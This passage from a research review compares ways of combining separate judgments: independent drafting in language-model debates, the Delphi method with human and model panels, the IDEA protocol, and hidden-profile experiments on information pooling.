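The two social causes apply only loosely to AI models, which save no effort by contributing less and have no reputation to protect. But training that rewards agreeable answers could have a similar effect if it leads a model to endorse an adequate proposal instead of offering a different one.

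A fourth cause is the mental narrowing that occurs when people hear other people's ideas. *Stuck on your ideas* (Fradera, 2011) describes research on this effect. It applies more directly to models, whose output depends on the text they are given. An earlier list of objections can draw a model towards similar ones, much as a number can anchor an estimate. An isolated round prevents this in the first contributions.

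It cannot create differences that were never there, however, so four copies of one model may still produce largely the same list.

### Separate drafts in model debates

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested separate drafting with three copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model, each playing a different expert. In their standard debate, one agent proposed a solution and the others responded in turn. The later agents often just polished the first proposal instead of using their assigned expertise.

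In "All-Agents Drafting", every agent wrote its own solution before the discussion. In "Collective Improvement", the agents also drafted separately but never discussed their solutions. Instead, each agent saw only the solutions from the previous round and wrote a new one. Kaesberg and colleagues tested both on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. They report average gains over the standard debate of 3.3 percentage points for All-Agents Drafting and 7.4 points for Collective Improvement. The 3.3 figure is uncertain because the mean accuracies they list, 58.3% for the standard debate and 62.8% for All-Agents Drafting, differ by 4.5 points.

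Both methods also made the final answers less alike. On a measure of textual similarity where 1 means identical, the standard debate scored 0.888, separate drafting 0.870 and restricted communication 0.845. Telling agents to be more critical reduced similarity the most, to 0.843, but raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, so variety alone does not explain the gains from separate drafting and restricted communication. Unlike those two methods, the instruction to be critical changed how agents responded to what they saw rather than what they could see. The gains are relative to a debate built around one agent's draft, so they do not show that any discussion beats a simple vote on the separate drafts.

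Kaesberg and colleagues also compared ways of ending a debate. Under voting, several proposals could survive until the agents chose between them. Under consensus, the agents revised a shared answer until enough of them agreed. Average scores, in percent, were as follows:

| Test | One model reasoning alone | Debate with voting | Debate with consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
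| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

On average, consensus scored 2.8 points higher than voting on the three knowledge tests and 13.2 points lower on the three reasoning tests. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus makes agents check one another's facts, while voting lets them explore several lines of reasoning.

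The evidence for this division is thin. The two methods nearly tied on StrategyQA, and two-thirds of voting's advantage comes from the murder mysteries. Such puzzles usually have two suspects. If these do, guessing would score about 50%, and a score of 28% would suggest that many answers were missing or in the wrong form rather than that consensus impairs reasoning. Voting debates were also longer, averaging 3.4 rounds compared with 1.4, because agents could not vote until they had talked for three rounds.

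The voting method also has to make agents choose between answers. When agents could approve as many answers as they liked, they often approved all of them, and 59% of those debates ended without a decision. A panel of models asked which objections are serious may likewise accept the whole list, which is a reason to require a ranking.

*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) measured the range of arguments more directly. Three different models, two of them very small, discussed how 20 world events might affect US inflation. Each debate had two rounds and was repeated five times. The diversity score was the average share of words that two responses did not have in common. It was 0.717 when the models never saw one another's responses, 0.663 when they answered in turn, and 0.640 when they answered separately and then read the others' responses.

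All forms of interaction therefore reduced diversity, and the difference between the independent-first protocol and answering in turn was not statistically significant. Word overlap is a crude measure because a model that quotes a peer to disagree with it will share many of the peer's words. Part of the decline may therefore reflect models replying to one another rather than a narrower range of arguments.

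### What happens when separate ideas are pooled

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Outcomes*, avoided this problem by tracking individual claims. In their study, five agents discussed 40 news cases based on 20 Reuters reports. All five ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older model, but had different personas. They held four separate discussions of each case, covering causes, consequences, reactions and possible responses. Each discussion had four stages, and the agents always wrote the first stage separately. Jiang and colleagues compared five procedures for the later stages:

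- In free discussion, agents could read all the earlier responses and reply as they liked.
- In the nominal group technique, agents shared their ideas anonymously, clarified them, and then each wrote a private synthesis.
- In Delphi, a moderator model compiled anonymous feedback, and the agents revised their answers privately.
- In Policy Delphi, the moderator mapped the different positions and the reasons for them, and the agents responded to this map.
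- In brainwriting, a written form of brainstorming, each agent received one anonymous text at a time, responded to it, and passed the result on.

The first four procedures pool everyone's contributions, while brainwriting passes them along separate chains. Every procedure, including free discussion, began with an isolated stage, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of having one. It does measure how much of the initial variety each procedure preserves.

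To measure agreement, a model split each response into single claims and found the closest match to each claim in another agent's response. It scored each match from 0 to 1 for similarity of content, then multiplied that by a score for similarity of stance. Weak matches counted as zero. Suppose one agent makes four claims and another makes six, and two claims match with a score of 0.9 each. The average score is 1.8/4 = 0.45 over the first agent's claims and 1.8/6 = 0.30 over the second's, so the pair's agreement is the mean of the two, 0.375. The group's score is the average over all pairs.

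Jiang and colleagues ran each structured procedure in a core version, with only its basic steps, and in a full version with extra rules about what to write. The averages over the four discussions were as follows:

| Procedure | Agreement, first stage | Agreement, last stage | Distinct claims, first stage | Distinct claims, last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 0.222 | 0.501 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
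| Nominal group technique, core | 0.347 | 0.659 | 12.4 | 8.0 |
| Delphi, core | 0.378 | 0.620 | 12.3 | 8.6 |
| Policy Delphi, core | 0.357 | 0.600 | 13.3 | 8.1 |
| Brainwriting, core | 0.362 | 0.286 | 12.4 | 14.0 |
| Nominal group technique, full | 0.237 | 0.449 | 14.7 | 10.4 |
| Delphi, full | 0.260 | 0.285 | 14.1 | 14.6 |
| Policy Delphi, full | 0.245 | 0.386 | 18.6 | 12.2 |
| Brainwriting, full | 0.250 | 0.161 | 14.9 | 17.6 |

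In the core versions, groups started with almost the same agreement, an average of 0.361 for the three structured pooling procedures and 0.362 for brainwriting. By the last stage, agreement had risen to 0.626 with pooling and fallen to 0.286 with brainwriting. Pooling also reduced the number of distinct claims by about a third, while brainwriting slightly increased it.

Starting separately did not preserve breadth, because it controlled only what the agents read before their first response. After that, every agent in a pooling procedure read much the same material and condensed it into a paragraph. Because the agents were copies of one model, they probably tended to select the same points, and a claim that only one agent had made could easily drop out. In brainwriting, the agents kept reading different texts, so a claim could survive along one chain without spreading to the rest of the group.

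The nominal group technique, one of the core procedures, also narrowed the discussion by design, because agents could not add new claims after the first stage. This ban does not explain most of the drop in distinct claims, since the number fell by 30% under Delphi, which had no such ban, and by 36% under the nominal group technique.

The first-stage responses still exist after the discussion, just as the chart does in a human meeting, so the organiser need not lose any claims when the final responses contain fewer. An organiser who wants breadth can keep the first-stage responses and use the discussion to clarify and assess the claims. Someone who reads only the final responses will see a much narrower range.

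The extra rules in the full versions offset some of the narrowing. Agents using the nominal group technique had to protect uncommon views, and those using Delphi had to cover minority positions and uncertainties. Agents using Policy Delphi had to give the strongest opposing case, and those using brainwriting had to consider risks and alternative scenarios. With these rules, agreement under Delphi hardly rose and the number of distinct claims did not fall. Averaged over all stages, every structured procedure produced more distinct claims with the rules than without them in all 40 cases.

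Resistance to influence does not explain all of that increase, because under Policy Delphi the rules raised the number of distinct claims from 13.3 to 18.6 in the first stage, before any agent had seen another's response. But the new points displaced facts from the original report. Under the nominal group technique, the preservation of those facts fell from 0.766 to 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1.

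Jiang and colleagues measured how much information the claims contained, not whether they were correct. About nine in ten claims went beyond the news report, including predictions, proposals and guesses about causes that nobody checked. A procedure can therefore score well on breadth by encouraging speculation, and pooling may remove bad claims along with good ones. To find out which claims pooling removes, researchers could have experts rate every claim, as Girotra and colleagues did with product ideas, and then check whether the best claims from the isolated stage remain at the end.

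## Revising estimates through anonymous feedback

The simplest way for a group to estimate a number, such as the cost of a project or the probability of an accident, is to average its members' separate estimates. In the Delphi method, members can also revise their estimates in private after a facilitator shows them an anonymous summary of the first answers. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, began developing the method in the late 1940s. Because members exchange views without meeting, Delphi's record helps to show whether feedback improves on a plain average.

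### How Delphi works

In the first round of a Delphi study, each expert works alone and writes down an estimate and, in most versions, the reasons for it. The facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary. It usually gives the median and the two quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers, and may include the main arguments for higher and lower values. Each expert then submits a new estimate. This repeats for up to a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing, and the median or mean of the last round becomes the group's estimate.

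As Dalkey explained in *The Delphi Method* (1969), each feature addresses a problem with meetings. Anonymity weakens the influence of dominant people, controlled feedback keeps out irrelevant talk, and taking a median means that nobody has to agree with the result. But some versions put pressure back on dissenters. In the four-questionnaire version that Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) describes in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, the facilitator asks experts whose answers fall outside the middle half to defend or re-evaluate them, and asks nothing of the others. An expert who wants to avoid the extra work can move towards the median.

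Suppose five experts estimate how many days a port will need to reopen after a storm, and the true answer is 40. The table shows their first estimates and two ways the second round might go:

| Expert | First round | Second round, everyone moves halfway to the median | Second round, B's reason persuades others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 35 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| D | 70 | 65 | 55 |
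| E | 110 | 85 | 75 |
| Median | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Range | 90 | 45 | 40 |
| Error of the median | 20 | 20 | 5 |

If everyone moves halfway to the median, the range halves and the average individual error falls from 28 days to 20, but the group's estimate is as wrong as before. Expert B, who had the exact answer, is now 10 days off. In the last column, B has pointed out that a similar port reopened after about 40 days, and the others give this some weight, so the median falls to 45. The two second rounds have almost the same range, so someone who saw only the final answers could not tell which exchange had improved the group's estimate.

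Dalkey explained this by noting that if people move towards the median but never past it, the median stays where it is. The group's answer can improve only if somebody crosses the median, as D does in the last column, or moves off it, as C does. The median alone gives them no reason to do either.

### The RAND experiments

Dalkey and Helmer (1963) reported the best-known early study in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. According to FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?*, they estimated how many 20-kiloton atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut US munitions output to a quarter of its level. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360, according to heise online's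 *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The study showed that feedback can bring experts' estimates closer together, but it couldn't show whether the estimates became more accurate, because nobody could check the answer.

In 1968, Dalkey and colleagues therefore turned to questions whose answers they could look up, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The participants were students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. Each group typically answered 20 questions, saw the median and quartiles of its answers, and answered again. On 220 questions in 11 groups, the median became more accurate 89 times, stayed the same 80 times and became less accurate 51 times, so 64% of the changes were improvements. In every group, the median improved at least as often as it worsened.

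But the gains were small, and Dalkey described the improvement as much less dramatic than the convergence. People who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than people who changed them. Becker and colleagues found the same mechanism in their networks almost fifty years later. But how far people shifted their answers depended mainly on their distance from the median and only slightly on their distance from the truth.

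Feedback made agreement a less reliable sign of accuracy. In the first round, the average error rose in proportion to the spread of the answers, so a wide spread was a useful warning of error, although the correlation across individual questions was only 0.26. After feedback, the error was larger for any given spread because the answers had moved closer together faster than they had moved towards the truth. Dalkey concluded that the groups had converged too much.

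Some of the improvement could have come from second thoughts rather than feedback, and Dalkey tested this with an early reflection control. One group answered the same 20 questions again a day later without seeing feedback. Its median improved on nine questions and got worse on nine. When this group received feedback in a third round, its median improved on six questions and got worse on six. A parallel group that saw feedback in the second round improved on eight and got worse on five. Another group, which reconsidered after half an hour without feedback, improved on four and got worse on seven. Rethinking alone therefore did not help, but the evidence that feedback helped is thin.

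Dalkey also compared questionnaires with meetings. Two groups of five each answered half of the 20 questions by questionnaire and half in a meeting, and the questionnaire answer was closer to the correct one on 13. The meetings were better organised than most, with a fairly strict agenda, a leader chosen at random and a list of relevant facts. Still, if the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time.

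### Feeding back numbers or reasons

Dalkey's experiments did not show that reasons improve estimates more than numbers alone, even though a reason can indicate which way to revise. In one experiment, people whose second answers lay outside the middle half of the first-round answers had to explain them, and everyone in the group then saw a summary of the explanations alongside the usual statistics. Their answers improved no more than those of a control group that saw only the statistics. In the earlier comparison with meetings, where the questionnaire groups also exchanged reasons, answers were most accurate in round two and became less accurate after that.

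The students who gave those reasons did not know the answers, so their explanations were also opinions. Dalkey warned that feeding back hard information might have a different effect, which none of the experiments had tested. In the port example, B's contribution is useful because it is a fact the others lacked.

Rowe and Wright found stronger support for sharing reasons in a 1996 forecasting experiment, which compared it with statistical feedback and with no feedback. People who read others' reasons changed their forecasts less often, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. In the other two conditions, people moved their forecasts further but did not reliably become more accurate. This fits Dalkey's finding that people shift their answers toward a median they are shown, whether or not it is right.

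The reasons people give for their estimates can also carry the social influence that anonymity is meant to remove. In an experiment reported in *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques* (Boje and Murnighan, 1978), participants supported their estimates by mentioning that they had taken an astronomy course or handled money in a bank. A reader who doesn't know the writer's name may still defer to the claimed expertise. A facilitator who wants to pass on evidence but not status has to edit out such remarks.

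### Delphi compared with averages and meetings

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright, is the standard summary of the evidence from human groups. It counts which method did better in each published comparison. Delphi did better than the average of separate estimates made without feedback ("statistical groups") in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. It did better than ordinary interacting groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. The review found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured procedures, such as the nominal group technique.

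Delphi's count of wins against plain averages is more impressive than its count against meetings. It also matters more, since a plain average takes less work than any procedure with a second round. But a count of wins gives a tiny improvement the same weight as a large one. The count against meetings is fragile. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, removed two papers that had not measured accuracy on numerical tasks, which left Delphi with three wins, one loss and two ties. If the methods were equally good, Delphi would win at least three of four decided comparisons 31% of the time.

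Gustafson, Shukla and colleagues (1973) got a contrary result when they asked people for the odds that a person of a given height or weight was a man or a woman. According to Boje and Murnighan's summary, Delphi was no more accurate than discussion or separate work, and estimates made after feedback were no better than the first ones and sometimes worse. Groups were most accurate when they estimated separately, talked, and then estimated separately again. This suggests that conversation helped in a way that written feedback did not, although Graefe and Armstrong list two later studies that found no difference between this procedure and Delphi.

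Boje and Murnighan had 324 students answer two of the height and weight problems and two almanac questions, each three times. Between rounds, Delphi participants read one another's estimates and reasons, while members of nominal groups discussed theirs. A third set reconsidered alone, which again controls for reflection, and the researchers averaged their answers in randomly formed groups.

The averages of people who had reconsidered alone were slightly more accurate than Delphi's, but the difference was not significant. They were significantly more accurate than those of the nominal groups. Confidence rose from round to round in all three conditions, so people became surer of their answers even without feedback. The study used only four problems and at most seven groups of each size per method, which is too few to rank the methods reliably.

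Graefe and Armstrong ran the most direct comparison, assigning 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each of four methods. Each group answered ten questions about percentages. Meeting groups settled on a joint answer. Members of nominal groups estimated separately, talked, and estimated separately again. Delphi groups exchanged anonymous estimates and comments by computer over two rounds. In prediction markets, participants traded contracts whose payoff depended on the right answer, and the final price served as the estimate.

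| Method | Average error, in percentage points | More accurate than meetings | Less accurate than meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 2 questions | 0 questions |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 1 question | 1 question |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 0 questions | 3 questions |
| Face-to-face meetings | 7.21 | – | – |

The last two columns count only statistically significant differences. Across all ten questions, the four methods did not differ significantly. Only Delphi improved significantly on the average of its members' first estimates, and the gain was modest.

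Participants had little to gain from interacting on these questions. They all drew on much the same general knowledge, and Graefe and Armstrong expect structured methods to do better when people hold different information. Each question also stated a related figure, for example that 4.1% of the US population was aged 65 or over in 1900, before asking for the percentage in 2000. If this shared anchor biased all the first estimates in the same direction, sharing them could not have corrected the error.

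Participants' opinions of the procedures did not match how accurate the procedures were. They rated nominal groups best on most measures, including satisfaction and effectiveness. Delphi participants reported the most disagreement but were the most confident in their group's answers, while members of face-to-face meetings were the least confident. An organisation that chose a procedure by asking participants how well it worked would probably pick one that involves talking.

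### Why the evidence is hard to interpret

Many Delphi studies compare a panel's last round with either its first round or an unstructured meeting. The comparison with the first round lacks a control group that reconsiders its estimates without feedback. The unstructured meeting is a weak baseline because a simple average of separate estimates may also beat it.

Researchers also use the name "Delphi" for quite different procedures. Rowe and Wright observe that the typical laboratory version differs from the original concept in ways that make it hard to generalise about Delphi. Dalkey's students, for example, saw medians and quartiles for questions on which nobody was an expert, whereas RAND designed the method for specialists who could explain their disagreements. The editors' *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that validation studies are few and often leave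 out the relevant conditions, so readers cannot tell which parts of the procedure made a difference.

Another problem is that many applications treat consensus as success. When the true answer is unknown, the organiser can measure only convergence, and a rule to stop once the experts agree guarantees that the study ends in agreement. In *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. His verdict predates much of the research in Rowe and Wright's review and looks too harsh for numerical questions with known answers, but it remains a fair description of studies that report only convergence. The same caution applies to qualitative studies because pooled feedback can also narrow the range of claims, as it did in the core Delphi procedure that Jiang and colleagues tested.

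### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which Hanea and colleagues published in 2017, combines Delphi's private estimates with open discussion. Each participant first investigates the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. For quantities, participants also state how confident they are that the true value lies in their range. They then see everyone's anonymous estimates and discuss them with a facilitator, who encourages them to share evidence and check whether they understand the question the same way. Each participant then gives a second private estimate, and the organiser averages these. The group doesn't need to reach agreement.

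Unlike a round of statistics, this order lets participants ask why an estimate is so high and discover that two people have answered different questions. Asking for the range first also makes people consider extreme values before they commit to a best guess.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the procedure on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups and scored the estimates once the outcomes were known. Pooled estimates were almost always better than individual ones, and estimates improved after discussion. Forecasting real events is closer to practical use than answering almanac questions. But the study compared the same people before and after discussion, so the improvement could have come from the discussion, from a second look at the question,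 or from facts that participants found in between.

### Delphi with panels of language models

A Delphi study with human experts can take months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replace the experts and the facilitator with language models, so that a study takes minutes. The goal is to estimate quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as the probability that an attacker with a certain level of AI assistance succeeds in developing malware.

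Their panel consists of k agents that run on the same model but have different personas, for instance a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The estimate of agent j in round r is

q̂ⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ = M(Q, E, πⱼ, F⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾)

Here M is the model, Q the quantity, E the evidence, πⱼ the agent's persona, and F⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾ the feedback from the previous round. F⁽⁰⁾ is empty, so the agents answer separately in round one. A mediator model then summarises the estimates, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of agreement and disagreement, without attributing views to particular agents or recommending a number. The agents revise their estimates using this summary, and the panel's estimate is the mean or median of the last round's estimates.

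Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on three cybersecurity benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for AI agents. They hid one agent's success rate and had a panel of five personas predict it from the other agents' results and descriptions. With the two most advanced models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the predictions correlated with the true success rates at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for predicting the mean of the other results.

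These figures come from a single round without feedback, so they measure the accuracy of averaged separate answers, not of Delphi. The highest correlations also partly reflect easy distinctions. On one benchmark, agents are far better at patching security flaws than at detecting them, so predicting the average for each type of task already gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a type of task, the panels' correlation was 0.71. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlations dropped to between −0.40 and 0.30, so most of the accuracy came from what the models knew about particular AI systems.

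Lorenz and Fritz used feedback only when they repeated three studies of human experts, each with two rounds. The studies covered malware development, ransomware attacks and the contribution of ice sheets to sea-level rise. In the malware study, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. Agreement was weaker for distant projections and open-ended counts. In the most demanding ransomware scenario, the median estimate of the number of attackers was 30 for the humans, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus 4.1.

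None of these quantities has a known true value, so the repeated studies measure agreement with experts who may be wrong. The benchmark tests had right answers but gave no feedback, so neither kind of study can show whether the second round made the estimates more accurate. Researchers could test this by adding a second round with feedback to the benchmark tests and comparing it with a reflection control.

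### What feedback did to the spread

The ransomware study cannot measure accuracy, but it shows that feedback reduced disagreement between personas much more than disagreement between models. Different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round and by only 0.5 after the mediator's summary. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 points after.

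Feedback thus removed almost four-fifths of the difference between personas but less than a tenth of the difference between models. Each panel ran on a single model and saw only its own feedback, so it converged on that model's answer without ever seeing the other models' arguments. A reader of one panel's final round would see five specialists in near-complete agreement, and no sign that another model, given the same evidence, put the figure several points higher or lower.

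The personas had also added little variety to begin with. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists in the malware study with five identical "superforecasters", the panels' estimates changed by an average of 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. A panel of personas running on one model therefore still has most of the shared error that Fortuna and Bertalanič measured in repeated runs.

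For these reasons, Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, rather than by the spread of the final answers. Dalkey's results with students support this, since feedback there also reduced the spread more than the error. Even the first-round spread is only a rough guide, because it indicated where the panels were least certain but not how far off they might be. An organiser who wants to estimate the uncertainty should keep the first answers and run the panel on several models.

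One question in the ransomware study shows how convergence can eliminate a correct answer. The agents had to estimate the average ransom, and in their worksheet 30% of victims pay, with an average payment of $550,000. The human experts took this to mean the average among victims who pay. In each model's panel, four of the five personas instead began from the average over all successful attacks, 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000. The fifth read the question as the humans had.

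In the Opus 4.1 panel, the mediator reported a mean of $254,000 for the lowest level of AI assistance and noted that one expert's estimate was much higher. That expert cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, on the grounds that it was an outlier. Its counterpart in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate, explaining that the others were probably mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to remove the ambiguity, every first-round estimate at that level was within 6% of $550,000.

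Exchanging reasons could not have settled the matter in the Opus panel, because the written reasons never mentioned the multiplication by 30%. It appeared only in the models' reasoning traces, the working text a model produces before its answer, which the mediator did not pass on. The human discussion in IDEA is meant to catch this kind of misunderstanding. A mediator model could try to do the same by asking each agent how it interprets the question and which figures it started from, then reporting the answers alongside the estimates.

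### Tests that measure accuracy after revision

Other Delphi panels of models have mostly addressed questions that nobody can score yet. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) ran five rounds on the future of generative AI and repeated the study three times to see whether the results were similar. Similar results would show that the procedure is repeatable, but not that its predictions are accurate.

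*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) comes closer to the test that Lorenz and Fritz's study lacks. It used 202 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Three models each gave a probability with reasons, read the other two forecasts under labels such as "Forecaster 3", and then forecast again. The instructions said they did not have to change their forecasts. Each model saw the others' full arguments rather than a median, because no mediator condensed the answers.

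When the three forecasters were different models with the same background information, revision reduced the error by about 4% on a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Revision did not help when the forecasters were three copies of one model. The copies are a partial control for the effect of reconsidering a forecast, because they also reconsidered theirs but read little that they would not have produced themselves. Reconsidering alone is therefore unlikely to explain the mixed panel's improvement. That improvement was small, and it appeared in only one of the two conditions with different models. There was no clear improvement in the other condition, where each model had received different information and feedback should have been more useful.

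## What discussion adds to separate judgments

A vote or an average can use only what participants put into their answers. Suppose one engineer knows that a valve has failed and another knows that the backup pump is out for repair. Each may separately judge the plant safe, and combining two verdicts of "safe" cannot reveal the danger. One engineer has to tell the other what they know. This is the best argument for interaction, and psychologists have designed a task to test whether groups share such information when they talk.

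### When nobody can find the answer alone

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, describe three people who must choose between options A and B. Eleven equally convincing facts bear on the choice, seven for A and four for B, so anyone who knew them all would choose A. But each person knows only some of them:

| Member | Known facts for A | Known facts for B | Preference |
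|---|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1 to b4 | A |

Each member sees three facts for A and four for B, so if they vote separately, B, the wrong option, wins 3–0. Averaging ratings fails too, because every member rates B higher. Adding members with similar sets of facts would only enlarge the wrong majority. The members all make the same mistake because they share all the evidence for B and little of the evidence for A, an arrangement psychologists call a hidden profile.

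Stasser and Titus tested whether discussion would uncover the best option by asking groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight positive features, while B and C had four each. In one of three conditions, everyone read the complete descriptions. In the other two, each student read all of A's negative features but only two of its positive ones, although the four students together still had every fact. In one of these conditions, the partial descriptions favoured B for everyone. In the other, they favoured B for half the group and C for the other half.

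| What members read | Members preferring A before discussion | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 83% |
| Partial facts, all favouring B | 25% | 24% |
| Partial facts, favouring B or C | 21% | 12% |

Discussion helped when all members already had the facts, but failed when each had only some of them and could have learned the most from the others. A candidate who started with majority support won in 30 of 31 groups. Only seven groups with partial facts chose candidate A, and each included at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

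The students read the descriptions alone and recorded a private preference before they met, so this was an independent-first protocol. The experimenters also warned them that other members might have different information. The protocol still failed, which shows that an isolated round followed by ordinary conversation may not bring out the evidence that a vote misses.

### Why groups leave evidence unspoken

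Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose X, Y and Z each have a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all three know then comes up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. X must hear at least two of the four missing facts to switch to A, since one would only produce a 4–4 tie, and the probability of hearing at least two is 35%.

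People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer. If this halves the chance that Y and Z mention a fact for A, the probability that X hears enough to switch falls to 11%. Stasser and Titus proposed both biases to explain their results. They also found that when each student had read only some of the facts, discussion made students remember more of the winner's good points, most of which everyone in the group had already read.

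Later studies found the same failure. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had all the information. Groups also mentioned far more of the facts everyone knew than of the facts only one member knew.

More discussion does not help if the extra talk covers only facts that everyone already knows. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Everyone knew half of the facts, and the researchers divided the rest among the members. The quality of the decision depended only on how many of the divided facts the group discussed.

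A group's beliefs about its task also matter. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, groups of students discussed a murder mystery, some believing that the evidence was sufficient to identify the culprit and others that they could only make a judgment. When different members held the crucial clues, the groups that thought the case was solvable found the culprit more often. Memory is another obstacle for people. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes attribute failure partly to information overload and to selective recall of facts that support a person's first choice. Written notes would ease both problems.

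### Hidden profiles among language models

Language models can keep every fact they receive in context, so forgetting is a less likely explanation if they fail. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) introduced HiddenBench, a set of such tasks for models. Two checks show whether a task contains a hidden profile. A model that receives all the facts should be right at least 80% of the time, which shows that the task isn't too hard. Models that have only their own share of the facts should be right at most 20% of the time before they talk, which shows that they need one another's information.

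HiddenBench has 65 tasks, some of them from earlier studies of people. *Consilience* (2026) reports persistent failures in tests of 15 models from four families, in which the agents together had enough information but still agreed on a wrong answer. Larger models and models with stronger general reasoning were not reliably better at pooling facts. The newest models may therefore still have this problem, although only a new test could settle it.

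When facts are split among models, one model can be given all of them, a remedy that committees often lack. The 80% check means this works on most HiddenBench tasks. Discussion is useful when the facts can't go to one place, for example because the documents are too long or confidential, or because each agent discovers something different while it works.

### Talking before or after estimating

Hidden-profile experiments test whether discussion can bring out facts, but not whether people should make estimates before it begins. *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* (Minson, Mueller and Larrick, 2018) tested this directly by varying whether two people estimated a quantity separately before discussing it. The study compared each pair's answer with the average of separate estimates.

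When pairs made separate estimates first, the value of discussion depended on the question. If the possible answers covered a wide range, discussion beat averaging because it helped people catch extreme errors. Suppose a river is 4,000 km long and two people guess 3,000 and 60,000. The average is 31,500, but if they talked briefly, they would probably realize that the second guess was absurd. If the answers had natural limits, as percentages do, discussion did about as well as averaging. Guesses of 30% and 60%, for example, leave less error to correct.

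Discussion greatly reduced accuracy on both types of question when pairs had not made estimates first. These pairs considered a narrower range of answers, much as people in the anchoring experiments stayed close to the first number they saw. This is the clearest evidence from human studies that an isolated round is worth having even when discussion follows.

An earlier experiment by Minson and Mueller indicates how large the loss can be. In it, 252 people estimated nine quantities about US geography, demographics and commerce, either alone or in pairs after discussion (Medical Xpress, 2012). The pairs, who had made no separate estimates, were off by 40.4 percentage points on average, about 17% more than the 34.4-point error from averaging the estimates of two people who worked alone (Minson and Mueller, 2013).

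No pairs in the experiment made separate estimates before talking, so this difference combines the effect of discussion with the effect of skipping those estimates. The 2018 experiments varied whether participants made separate estimates first, which makes it possible to separate the two effects.

Pairs in the earlier experiment were also more confident than individuals and gave less weight to other people's estimates. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt objected that a pair should give less weight to outside advice, since its answer already combines two opinions. Minson and Mueller replied by calculating the weights that would have produced the correct answer when a pair's estimate was combined with an individual's. These were 47.1% for the pair and 52.9% for the individual, a difference that was not statistically significant. A pair that had talked from the start thus provided no more information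 than one person working alone.

Exchanging separate estimates without talking has a different weakness. Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011) found that people gave too little weight to a partner's estimate when it differed from their own. In their study, discussion improved accuracy more than exchanging numbers alone did.

### Larger groups that estimate, talk and estimate again

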